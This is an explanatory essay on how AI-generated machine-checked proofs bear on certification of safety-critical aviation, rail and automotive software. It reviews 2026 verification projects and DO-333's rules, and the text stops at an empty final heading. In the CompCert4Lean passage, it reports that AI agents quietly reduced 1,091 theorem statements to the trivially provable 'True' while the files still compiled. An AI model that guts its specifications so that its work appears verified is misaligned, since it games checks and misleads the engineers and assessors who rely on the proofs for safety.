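# Should cheap AI-generated proofs change the certification rules for safety-critical software?

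## How safety-critical software is approved and what a machine-checked proof shows

Safety-critical software can injure or kill people if it malfunctions. Examples include the code that moves an airliner's control surfaces, sets a railway signal or applies a car's brakes. Industry standards specify the evidence a developer must produce before such code goes into service, mostly documents, reviews and tests. The standards for aviation, rail and cars also accept mathematical proof, but few projects have used it because a proof about a real program used to take specialists months or years. AI has begun to reduce that time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, describes an AI coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. Whether the certification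 rules should change depends on how approval works now and what a proof establishes.

### From hazards to integrity levels

Approval begins with a hazard analysis of the whole aircraft, train or car. Engineers list the ways each function can fail and grade each failure by the harm it could do. For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines five grades in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each harmful kind of failure. DO-178C, the airborne software standard published by the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, assigns a software level to each grade and a number of objectives to each level.

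| Failure condition | Typical worst effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, discomfort | about 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
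| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E | 0 |

The ceilings apply to the whole failure, including any hardware causes. Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a program by running it, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software also does not wear out, so engineers cannot estimate a wear-out rate from samples. A program fault is a mistake someone made, and it causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur.

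Engineers traditionally found design errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and these methods still work for simple systems. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex or highly integrated systems. The applicant may then rely on development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and checking. The process is more rigorous when a failure would be more severe. An integrity level therefore describes how rigorous the process is, although people often read it as a measured failure rate.

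Other sectors use the same idea with different labels. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European rail software standard known as EN 50716, has five levels, from Basic Integrity up to safety integrity level (SIL) 4, but SIL 1 and SIL 2 call for the same techniques, and so do SIL 3 and SIL 4. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, also runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Car makers use ISO 26262, whose levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

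Standards also differ in what they require at each level. The rail standard has tables that rank techniques, including proof, as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended at each level. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must record the reason and the substitute, unless the tables already list the chosen combination as approved. DO-178C mostly states what the developer must show and leaves the choice of activities open, so an aviation developer can use a proof as a way of meeting an objective.

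### Who reviews the evidence and who decides

Suppose an aircraft maker requires that the flight computer never command a control-surface angle beyond 25 degrees. The evidence that the software meets this requirement is a chain of records linking it to a more detailed requirement, then to lines of code, then to test cases and their results. Reviewers have checked each link, and analyses cover properties that are hard to test, such as the longest time a calculation can take. An assessor follows the chain in both directions, looking for requirements that nobody tested and code that serves no requirement. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, meaning that the person who checks an item cannot be the person who wrote it.

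In aviation, the certification authority makes the final decision. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) treats DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. An applicant who chooses it must satisfy every objective for the software's level and submit key records to the certification office, which can ask for the rest. Evidence receives certification credit when the authority accepts that it satisfies an objective. Its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, has the same structure of objectives, activities and evidence. Both the FAA and EASA approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment.

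In rail, several parties share the approval decision. From SIL 1 upward, CENELEC requires an Assessor. The supplier or the customer may appoint the Assessor, who may work for the supplier if organisationally independent of the project team. The Assessor has access to all project documents, judges whether the team chose techniques that suit the level and applied them properly, can ask for more verification work, and writes a report.

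*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (European Commission, 2013) governs risk assessment on EU railways. It requires an independent assessment body to examine how the company behind a significant change has managed its risks. The company then grants the change "safety acceptance" on the basis of that body's report. If the system needs authorisation to enter service, a safety authority gives it. An assessor can therefore delay a project by rejecting a proof, but if the assessor accepts it, the company must still grant safety acceptance and the safety authority may still need to authorise the system.

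In Europe, and in other countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations in the same way, an approval authority grants type approval before a car model goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, checks afterwards and can order recalls. ISO 26262 is an industry standard, not a law, so an assessor hired by the manufacturer or its supplier will often judge a proof about brake software.

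### One small function and one property

The following function, in the programming language C, takes a commanded angle for a control surface in whole degrees and limits it to the range from −25 to +25.

```c
int limit_angle(int cmd) {
    if (cmd > 25)  return 25;
    if (cmd < -25) return -25;
    return cmd;
}
```

One property that an engineer would want of it, assuming 32-bit integers, is:

∀ cmd ∈ [−2³¹, 2³¹ − 1]: −25 ≤ limit_angle(cmd) ≤ 25

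In words, the result stays within the limits for every command. A precise statement of this kind is called a specification. This one is weak, because a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy it.

A test runs the function on one input. Given 40, the function returns 25, which establishes the property only for that input. Three tests, with the inputs 10, 40 and −40, execute every line. If a programmer had typed 35 instead of 25 in the first comparison, all three tests would still pass, but the function would return 30 for a command of 30 degrees. A careful tester would also try 26 and catch this mistake, but other mistakes affect only inputs that no tester thinks to try. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, describe a bug in Amazon's database service DynamoDB that went unnoticed through extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing.

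A proof covers all inputs at once instead of trying particular numbers. Let cmd be any integer in the range. If cmd exceeds 25, the function returns 25, and if cmd is below −25, it returns −25. Both values are within the limits. Otherwise, cmd is already from −25 to 25, and the function returns it unchanged. These cases cover every integer, so the property holds for all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. With the mistyped 35, the proof fails in the last case because the comparisons establish only that cmd is at most 35.

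A desktop computer could quickly run this function on all four billion inputs. With a second 32-bit input, there would be 2⁶⁴ combinations, and testing them all would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second. A flight-control program has many inputs, as well as values that persist from one cycle to the next. The length of the argument by cases depends on the structure of the code, not on the number of possible inputs.

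A machine-checked proof is an argument of this sort written out in enough detail for a program, the proof checker, to verify every step against the rules of logic. CENELEC describes formal proof similarly, with engineers placing assertions at points in the program, then using logical rules to show that the code leads from each assertion to the next and that the program terminates. The angle limiter has no loop, so it clearly terminates. AI-written proofs are worth considering because the checker examines the steps and not their origin, so a valid proof from an unreliable author is still valid.

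### Four families of techniques

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and showing that it has stated properties. The four families relevant here differ in what they guarantee and in how much human work they needed before AI.

Abstract interpretation analyses a program using ranges of values instead of single numbers. For the angle limiter, it starts with the full range of 32-bit integers. The returns inside the two comparisons give 25 and −25, and the final return gives a value from −25 to 25, so the analyser proves the property without human help. In larger programs, the analyser is designed to overestimate which values can occur. A sound analyser misses no overflow or division by zero, but its alarms may be false, so an engineer has to investigate them. Abstract interpretation is usually used to find standard run-time errors, which don't require anyone to write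 a specification, and most of the human work is sorting alarms.

Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If a property fails, the tool returns the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. The technique suits control logic, where it can check, for example, whether some order of switch settings could bypass the limiter. The number of states grows very quickly as variables are added. The remedies that CENELEC lists include analysing only high-level designs, analysing only the most critical components, and drastically reducing the ranges of variables. The search is automatic, but choosing these simplifications has taken skill. Each one is a point where the model may differ from the program, and the guarantee applies only to the model.

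Deductive verification with automatic solvers relies on contracts, which state what a function assumes and what it ensures. An engineer writes the contract beside the function, a tool turns both into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove them. Galois' *formal methods*, a guide from a company that specialises in such work, gives an example similar to the angle limiter. In it, a C function returns true when a reactor temperature is below 2,200, and the contract specifies the correct result for temperatures below that value and for those at or above it. A successful proof guarantees that the function does what the contract states for every input that meets its assumptions. Solvers handle small functions like these without help. Loops take more work, because an engineer usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass, and has to rework the annotations when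 the solver finds no answer.

Proof assistants, such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, can express almost any mathematical statement, including that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates. A small trusted core, the kernel, checks each step of a proof, but until recently people had to supply most of the steps. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. The figures for seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof in Isabelle, are about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The effort could be worthwhile. Bernardi and colleagues report that Airbus used CompCert to cut the worst-case running time of some of its programs by 12 per cent.

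Galois places code-level contracts near the easy end of a scale from easy to challenging, and theorem provers, which include proof assistants, at the challenging end. The company considers it untenable to apply theorem provers across an entire system, for four reasons: the methods do not always scale, the tools fall short of industrial standards of usability, engineers are often not mathematicians, and some systems interact with their surroundings in ways too complex to prove with today's technology. Scale, usability and training are largely matters of labour and skill, which AI can plausibly supply. Writing more proofs, however, does not supply missing facts about a system's surroundings.

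### Where a proved program can still fail

In the introduction to its standard, CENELEC warns that nobody knows how to prove that a safety-related program of reasonable complexity is free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design. The standard also describes formal proof as a technique. These positions are compatible because a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. People have proved that software of considerable complexity meets its specification, as CompCert and seL4 show.

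According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, someone who uses a verified compiler need trust only the specification and the proof checker. For software that steers a vehicle that list is too short. Even a verified compiler's proof rests on a description of the processor, and it contains nothing about the air or the track. A proved program can still fail in four places:

- **Specification.** The property in the proof may not be the property that safety requires.
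- **Checker.** A defect in the proof checker may let an invalid proof through.
- **Model of the machine.** The real processor, compiler or arithmetic may differ from its description in the proof. Bernardi and colleagues give the same definition of the factorial function in two languages; for the input 30, Haskell returns the right answer and OCaml, whose integers have a fixed size, a wrong one.
- **Environment.** Sensors, actuators, other software or people may violate the assumptions on which the proof relies.

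## Measuring how far AI has cut the cost of proofs

Assessors have seldom had to look for these weaknesses because few developers could afford a proof. AI has made proofs far cheaper to write, but it has done much less to cut the cost of the surrounding work, such as deciding what to prove and describing the machine.

### The price before AI

The seL4 kernel had only 8,700 lines of C in 2009, but its proof took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that each line of C needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. At that rate, a flight program of 100,000 lines would need about 230 person-years. CompCert took three person-years of work over five calendar years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). By version 3.17, the compiler core alone had grown to 149,038 lines of Rocq.

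In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He noted that even engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices rarely used formal methods, which he attributed to cost. He argued that for most systems the bugs were expected to cost less than the proof that would remove them, and that users bore much of the cost of the bugs anyway. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs.

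Kleppmann expected language models to change this, partly because they were becoming good at writing proofs. Their fabrications do little harm here, since the proof checker rejects an invalid step and the model tries again. The models were also producing a great deal of code that somebody had to check, and he preferred a proof to a human review. A specialist still had to guide the process in 2025, but Kleppmann thought it could become fully automatic within a few years. He expected writing the specification to become the hard part and culture to be the last obstacle.

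His economic argument needs adjusting for safety-critical software, where bugs are expensive but the developer already pays for the tests and reviews that the standard requires. A proof adds to that cost unless it replaces some of the work or catches faults early enough to save rework. Cheaper proofs add less, but they don't by themselves eliminate any of the required tests or reviews.

### What agents proved in 2026

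Most of the evidence on cost comes from projects published in the second half of 2026. In each project, AI agents (models that work through a long task by running tools and reacting to the output) wrote most or all of the proof.

The largest effort began with existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzz-tests open-source libraries, feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal-methods firm, turned such tests into theorems about compiled code. Each theorem covers one entry point, where a test passes its input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem states that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed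 assertion, for every input under 64 MB. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

Google DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, proved much more specific properties of a single program built around libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) explain that people and one agent write the specification in Lean, and a team of other agents searches for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that the people approved. One proved property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's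 messages. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers this small program, which handles one-to-one conversations, and not the whole library. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reports that the system proved the altered version insecure in both cases.

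Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used in teaching. Their main theorem is that if the user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages on the console. To prove this of the compiled bytes, they had to account for several processor cores running at once, interrupts, disk transfers and power failures at any moment. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

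Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, had agents write both a program and its proof. The program is a small JavaScript engine that generates machine code while it runs, a design that attackers often exploit in web browsers. The theorem is that the engine never crashes, whatever JavaScript it receives. Wang and colleagues instead had agents translate CompCert's verified core, including its proofs, from Rocq into Lean.

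Most of these proofs are about RISC-V, a comparatively simple processor design. The security firms Zellic and V12 are working on x86, the more complex design used in most desktop computers and servers. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library that Anthropic used and 316 in the x86 library. Zellic and V12 began in mid-September and by the end of October had proved a security property covering complete runs of one x86 program.

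| Project | Program | Proof | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines, Isabelle | about 20 person-years |
| CompCert, first version | C compiler | 42,000 lines including the compiler, Rocq | about 3 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | about 180 million lines, Rocq | 15 authors, a few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code | small program built on libsignal | about 6.5 million lines, Lean | 9 authors, four weeks |
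| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 1.6 million lines, Rocq | 2 authors, 102 days |
| SafeJIT | about 6,500 lines of C | 485,000 lines, Lean | 1 researcher, four weeks |
| CompCert4Lean | C compiler core | 4,908 proof obligations, Lean | 1 expert, about six weeks |

### Reading the numbers

Published line counts vary, sometimes widely. For the Signal work, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million" lines of proof, Schock gives over six million, and the technical report by Chaudhuri and colleagues gives about 6.5 million. The first figure is a lower bound, so it does not strictly contradict the others. The technical report's figure is the most useful because the report separates the proof from the roughly 26,000 lines of specification and processor description it depends on. For the Anthropic work, *Formal Verification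 is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines, while *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both give 180 million.

These totals no longer measure human effort. The seL4 proof has 23 lines for every line of program, SafeJIT about 75 and xv6 about 240. Proofs about compiled code are longer than proofs about C because they cover individual machine instructions, and there is little need for an agent to keep them short. When people wrote the proofs, a tenfold increase in length would have been prohibitively expensive. An assessor looking at an AI-written proof should care more about the 26,000 lines that the checker cannot verify, which are three times the length of the whole seL4 program.

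Human time per line of program is a better measure. If both people behind the xv6 proof worked full time for all 102 days, they spent a little over half a person-year, including the time to build their proof framework from scratch. That is roughly 96 per cent less time per line than seL4 took. The comparison is still rough, because the two theorems cover different properties of different kinds of kernel. The xv6 proof extends further down into the hardware, and the seL4 team had none of the tools and methods that later researchers inherited.

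SafeJIT seems to have taken even less effort. Its 6,500 lines took four weeks, including writing the engine, which is less than one per cent of the half a day per line that seL4 took. But Ebner proved only that the engine does not crash, not that it computes the right answers, and he reused parts of the xv6 framework. CompCert4Lean took about one twenty-sixth of the original compiler's person-time, but the agents had a finished proof to follow.

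Person-time also leaves out the cost of computing. Agents that write 180 million lines of proof use a lot of computing power, which a supplier would have to pay for.

### The work that people still did

The projects differ in how much thought the specification took. "The program does not crash" is a property that anyone can state once and apply to any program. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries in weeks partly because they got their specifications from existing fuzz tests. In one case, OpenNET reports, they worked from a written standard and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to it. A brake controller has no ready-made specification, so somebody has to decide what correct braking is and write it down.

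People did more of the work when the properties to be proved were more specific. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan themselves and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. For the Signal proofs, Schock reports that about one per cent of the code base went to people for review, which is still tens of thousands of lines.

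Translating CompCert needed less technical guidance. Of 1,071 human interventions, 88.8 per cent concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave the agents technical direction. But the first review of the translated definitions found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. The files had still compiled. Wang and colleagues caught the problem because they had AI reviewers compare the statements with the Rocq originals before anyone built large proofs on them. They ran 11 full rounds of review. A supplier proving new software would not be able to make this comparison, because it would have no original.

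Specialists at universities, AI laboratories and security firms ran these projects. An avionics supplier with no experience of proof assistants would probably pay more on its first attempt. Kleppmann's prediction has partly come true so far. Keles, writing in November 2026, considers formal verification already mainstream, and costs fell faster than most people in the field would have guessed. The other half of the prediction was full automation, which has arrived for proof search but not for the decisions around it.

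### How close this comes to control software

Most of the 2026 projects concern security software or the systems software beneath applications, but some of that software has a counterpart in vehicles. Flight computers and car controllers run operating systems, so xv6 is relevant, although it is a teaching system without the strict scheduling that a flight computer needs. CompCert4Lean is closer to what vehicles use, since Airbus has already used the original CompCert, but the port produces code only for x86-64 processors. The Signal work resembles the part of a railway system that authenticates radio messages to trains. The no-crash proofs rule out much the same errors as abstract interpretation does for control software today, though they apply to compiled code.

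A control law, the part of the program that turns sensor readings into commands, usually computes with floating-point numbers, the computer's approximation to real numbers. It also has to deliver each result by a deadline. These proofs mostly avoid both floating-point arithmetic and deadlines.

Floating-point arithmetic can invalidate the proof of the angle limiter. If the command is a floating-point number instead of a whole number, it may hold the special value NaN ("not a number"), which the hardware produces for operations such as zero divided by zero. NaN is neither above 25 nor below −25, because any such comparison with NaN is false, so the function returns NaN to the control surface. The earlier proof assumed that a command which fails both comparisons must lie within the limits, and this is not true of NaN. The engineer has to add a check to the program or show that the command can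 never be NaN. Rounding errors are harder to deal with. A controller that adds a small correction a hundred times a second also adds a small rounding error each time, and the engineer has to prove that the errors stay within bounds.

Ebner avoided the problem in a way that suits a JavaScript engine. His proof allows each floating-point operation to return any pattern of bits, and the engine checks every result before using it, so it stays safe even if the arithmetic is wrong. This approach would not work for an aircraft, because its safety depends on the value of the result.

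CompCert4Lean is more encouraging. A verified compiler needs an exact definition of floating-point arithmetic, and how to carry CompCert's definition over to Lean was one of five difficult design questions the team settled before starting the main translation. The agents proposed and implemented the solution. So agents can handle floating-point arithmetic accurately when the task is to preserve its meaning. The project did not attempt the different task of bounding a control law's rounding errors over thousands of cycles.

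Proofs that software meets its deadlines are further away. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, and an endless loop counts as safe under SafeJIT's theorem because the program never crashes. A flight computer that froze would satisfy properties of this kind. Proving a time limit also requires knowing how long each instruction takes on a real chip, which depends on what the processor did just before. The processor models in these projects describe what instructions do, not how long they take.

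Railway interlockings, which prevent conflicting routes for trains, are probably the best match among the three sectors. Their logic consists mostly of yes-or-no conditions and needs little or no floating-point arithmetic. AI proof tools can also be used on C code; Keles mentions that the company Harmonic applies its system to C programs and hardware designs. None of the projects in the table provides a cost for a flight-control law with floating-point arithmetic and a deadline.

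### What a supplier might save

As an invented example, suppose a proof project done entirely by people costs 100 units, of which 70 go on writing the proof and 30 on specification, modelling and review. If AI cuts the cost of proof writing by 95 per cent, roughly the fall estimated above for xv6, proof writing costs 3.5 units and the whole project 33.5, a saving of about two thirds. Specification, modelling and review still cost 30 units, but that is now about 90 per cent of the total.

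Even if proofs were free, the total would still be 30 units. If proof writing is a fraction *p* of the original cost and falls by a fraction *r*, the remaining cost is 1 − *pr* times the original. With *p* at 0.7, the total cannot fall by more than 70 per cent. Even if the agents' computing raised the cost of proof writing to 20 units, the total would be 50, half the original.

Practitioners describe the same shift. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification firm Runtime Verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

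Some of the 30 units are a one-time expense. Leip points out that the proof checker and the processor model can be reused for every later program, though each program needs its own statements. If the processor model accounts for 10 of the 30 units, a second program on the same processor would cost 23.5. Ebner's reuse of the xv6 framework is an early example. AI may also reduce the cost of drafting specifications, as AlphaProof Code's specification agent is meant to do, but someone still has to review the draft.

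Software changes after its first release, and each change can break the proof. Proofs about compiled code break especially easily, because a small edit in C or a new version of the compiler can alter instructions throughout the program. Suppose the software has five later releases, and each requires a completely new proof and 3 units of work on the specification, model and review.

| Cost in illustrative units | People write the proofs | AI writes the proofs |
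|---|---|---|
| First release: proof writing | 70 | 3.5 |
| First release: specification, modelling and review | 30 | 30 |
| Five later releases: proof writing | 350 | 17.5 |
| Five later releases: specification, modelling and review | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **465** | **66** |

AI now reduces the total by a factor of seven, compared with three for the first release alone. This assumes a completely new proof for each release, which favours AI. If each release affected only a fifth of the proof, the total would be 185 without AI and 52 with it, a factor of about 3.6. In either case the saving grows with the number of releases, and upkeep may matter more than the first proof to a supplier that maintains a product for 30 years.

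Some evidence suggests that agents can keep a proof up to date. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-6-astra, an OpenAI model, to make their compiler produce faster programs while preserving its correctness theorem. In 24 hours of active work, it produced 106 variants of the Lean version and 40 of the Rocq version that passed a full rebuild of the compiler and its proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also moved their entire xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean after completing it.

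In the compiler experiment, the theorem stayed the same, so each new variant needed a new proof but no new specification. Widening the angle limiter's range from 25 to 30 degrees, by contrast, would change the specification. An agent could probably repair the proof in minutes, but an engineer would still have to establish that 30 degrees is safe for the aircraft.

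## Finding what an aviation authority will accept a proof for

In aviation, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets the rules for replacing a review or test with a proof. RTCA published DO-333 in December 2011, and EUROCAE issued it as ED-216. Few companies have used it, and cost was only one of the reasons.

### How DO-178C binds an applicant

DO-178C has no legal force, and neither the FAA's advisory circular AC 20-115D nor its European counterpart, AMC 20-115D, makes it compulsory. An applicant may propose another way to comply, but it must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the particular product. Few applicants would want to show from first principles that their alternative is equivalent, so in practice DO-178C is a requirement.

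Until 2011, applicants had to persuade the authority to accept a proof, because the previous edition, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative method. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) quotes a user's complaint that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a study in NASA's report archive, points out that an applicant who follows DO-333 no longer has to justify formal methods as an alternative. EASA recognises DO-333 alongside DO-178C, in a document that matches the FAA's as far as practicable.

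The supplement adds to and modifies the objectives of DO-178C, so an applicant cannot use it alone. It applies only to applicants who want certification credit for formal analysis. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues (2010) describe the draft on behalf of the group that wrote it. They explain that applicants must comply with the supplement only if they plan to use formal analysis for verification. A supplier could therefore have AI agents attempt proofs only to find bugs, run every conventional test as before, and leave the proofs out of the certification file.

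### Declaring the method in the plan

An applicant first uses DO-333 when writing the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which describes to the authority how the project will comply. EASA expects the plan to list the objectives that apply to each software component, the documents they come from, and how the planned activities will satisfy them. A supplier might plan to use proof for the component that contains the angle limiter and testing for the one that drives the cockpit display. DO-333 changes what the plan must contain, but one of its tables omits the reference to these changes. *FTP1033 Missing references in DO-333/ED-216 Annex FM.A Table FM.A-10* (2022), an unofficial paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the RTCA and EUROCAE user group, corrects the omission.

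Some suppliers still develop new software with processes they set up under DO-178B, which EASA permits on certain conditions. If a supplier wants to use formal methods this way, EASA must already have accepted its process for them on an earlier certified project. A supplier proving software for the first time therefore has to move to DO-178C.

### Justifying the method and its assumptions

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The model must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, and the analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. A bug-finding tool that omits uncertain warnings does not meet this condition.

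According to Joyce, the soundness of a proof assistant depends on the logic, the software tools, any axioms that users add to the logic, and the assumptions about the subject matter. The added axioms deserve particular attention from an assessor because the checker accepts whatever follows from them, and a contradictory axiom makes every statement provable. Joyce also asked what an applicant should hand over as objective evidence of soundness. The draft gave no specific answer because it was meant to accommodate every established technique and future ones.

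The applicant must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. These assumptions typically concern the target computer and the range of values a sensor can deliver. For a floating-point version of the angle limiter, one assumption would be that the command is never NaN. The Signal proof described earlier depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description, and an applicant with a similar proof would have to find and justify every assumption in them.

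Most requirements begin as ordinary sentences, so somebody has to translate them into the formal notation. The applicant must show, by review or analysis, that the translation is conservative, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original. Joyce illustrates how a simplification can break this rule with a controller that switches a power supply on or off in response to three inputs, one of which an engineer leaves out of the model. In one simplified model, the power stays off after a switch-off command until a particular switch-on command arrives. In the real system the omitted input can also turn the power on, so the model yields a false conclusion, which matters if a technician is relying on the power being off. A conservative model would leave open whether the power comes back on. Brown and colleagues warn that a reviewer may struggle to establish that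 a formula is conservative if it differs too much from the original sentence.

### Choosing which reviews and tests to replace

Under DO-178C, engineers first turn the system requirements into high-level requirements, which describe what the software as a whole must do. They use these to derive an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler turns it into executable object code, the machine instructions that go into the equipment. At each step, the developer must show that the output complies with the input.

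DO-178C calls for reviews and analyses at every step before the object code. A proof is a kind of analysis, so DO-333 leaves the objectives for these steps unchanged and describes when a proof can satisfy them. If two adjacent levels are both written in formal notation, a proof can show that the lower one complies with the higher one. A proof can also show that requirements do not contradict one another, and it suits requirements containing "always" or "never", which no finite set of tests can generally establish. A person still has to review whether a derived requirement, which designers add without a direct source in a higher level, is correct and has a good reason to exist, because a proof cannot show either.

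DO-178B envisaged only testing for object code. DO-333 allows a proof to show that the object code meets its requirements, but the applicant has to connect the proof to the machine instructions. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) considered proofs of functional properties feasible only on source code. The applicant then has to establish property preservation, meaning that whatever was true of the source remains true after compilation. Most of the AI-written proofs from 2026 are about the compiled code itself and so avoid this step. Brown and colleagues had allowed for such proofs in 2010, provided the analysis gives each instruction the same meaning as the target hardware does. The applicant then has to justify the processor description instead of the compiler.

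An applicant who formally verifies object code must still justify the method. DO-333's table of object-code objectives does not list this requirement, which puzzled some readers. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that the relevant objective, FM-10, is in the next table and applies to any formal verification of object code.

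### Replacing structural coverage

A developer who relies on tests has to show that there were enough of them. DO-178C therefore requires structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. The strictest common measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. When tests leave some code unexercised, the developer has missed a test, missed a requirement or written code that serves no requirement.

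Coverage percentages mean nothing for a proof, which already takes in every path and every input. But the requirements may still be incomplete, and the program may still contain code that nobody asked for. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four conditions. The angle limiter can illustrate them if its low-level requirement gives the exact result for every command:

- 25, if cmd > 25
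- −25, if cmd < −25
- cmd, in every other case

The first condition is that the analysis covers each requirement completely. The applicant shows that every requirement has a proof and verifies the assumptions the proofs rely on.

Next, the set of requirements must be complete. The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and the inputs that produce each output. The earlier property, that the result lies between −25 and 25, fails because it does not determine which value the function returns. The three cases above pass because they do not overlap and together include every integer, and a tool can check both facts. A person must also review the set, because no tool can detect that a whole requirement is missing, such as a limit on how fast the control surface may move. According to Brown and colleagues, an applicant who cannot demonstrate completeness must go back to structural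 coverage.

The last two conditions exclude unintended data flow and extraneous code. This version of the limiter violates both:

```c
int limit_angle(int cmd) {
    last_cmd = cmd;
    if (cmd > 25)  return 25;
    if (cmd < -25) return -25;
    if (cmd > 90)  return 90;
    return cmd;
}
```

The function still returns the right value for every command, so a proof about the return value succeeds. But its first line copies the command, before it has been limited, into a variable that other parts of the program can read, and one of them might send it to the control surface. To rule this out, engineers specify which data each function may read and write, and compare the code with that specification. Companies traditionally made this comparison in dedicated code reviews. *Fan-C, a Frama-C plug-in for data flow verification* (Cuoq, Delmas and colleagues) presents a tool, developed with Airbus,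 that automates it.

The line that returns 90 can never run, because the function has already returned at the first comparison for any command above 90. Structural coverage would reveal this line because no test could reach it, but a proof about the return value would not. DO-333 requires the applicant to look for such code by review or by an analysis that is not formal. Moy and Ledinot trace this restriction to computability theory, which implies that no practical tool can find every piece of unreachable code without raising too many false alarms to be useful. People therefore have to read the source code to look for unreachable lines, even when a proof covers every requirement.

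Joyce reports that the drafting group concluded it was practical to establish coverage of a component by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture of the two. Joyce adds that if an applicant uses any testing to show that the object code complies, conventional structural coverage applies again. A supplier who proved nine requirements of a component and tested the tenth might then need enough tests to exercise the whole component, which would cancel most of the saving. Airbus's practice suggests a less strict reading. The company proves low-level requirements and tests high-level ones, and Moy and Ledinot, writing after the final text appeared, describe this as satisfying all four conditions. A supplier planning to mix proofs and tests within one component would be wise to agree on the approach with the authority before starting work.

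### The tests that always remain

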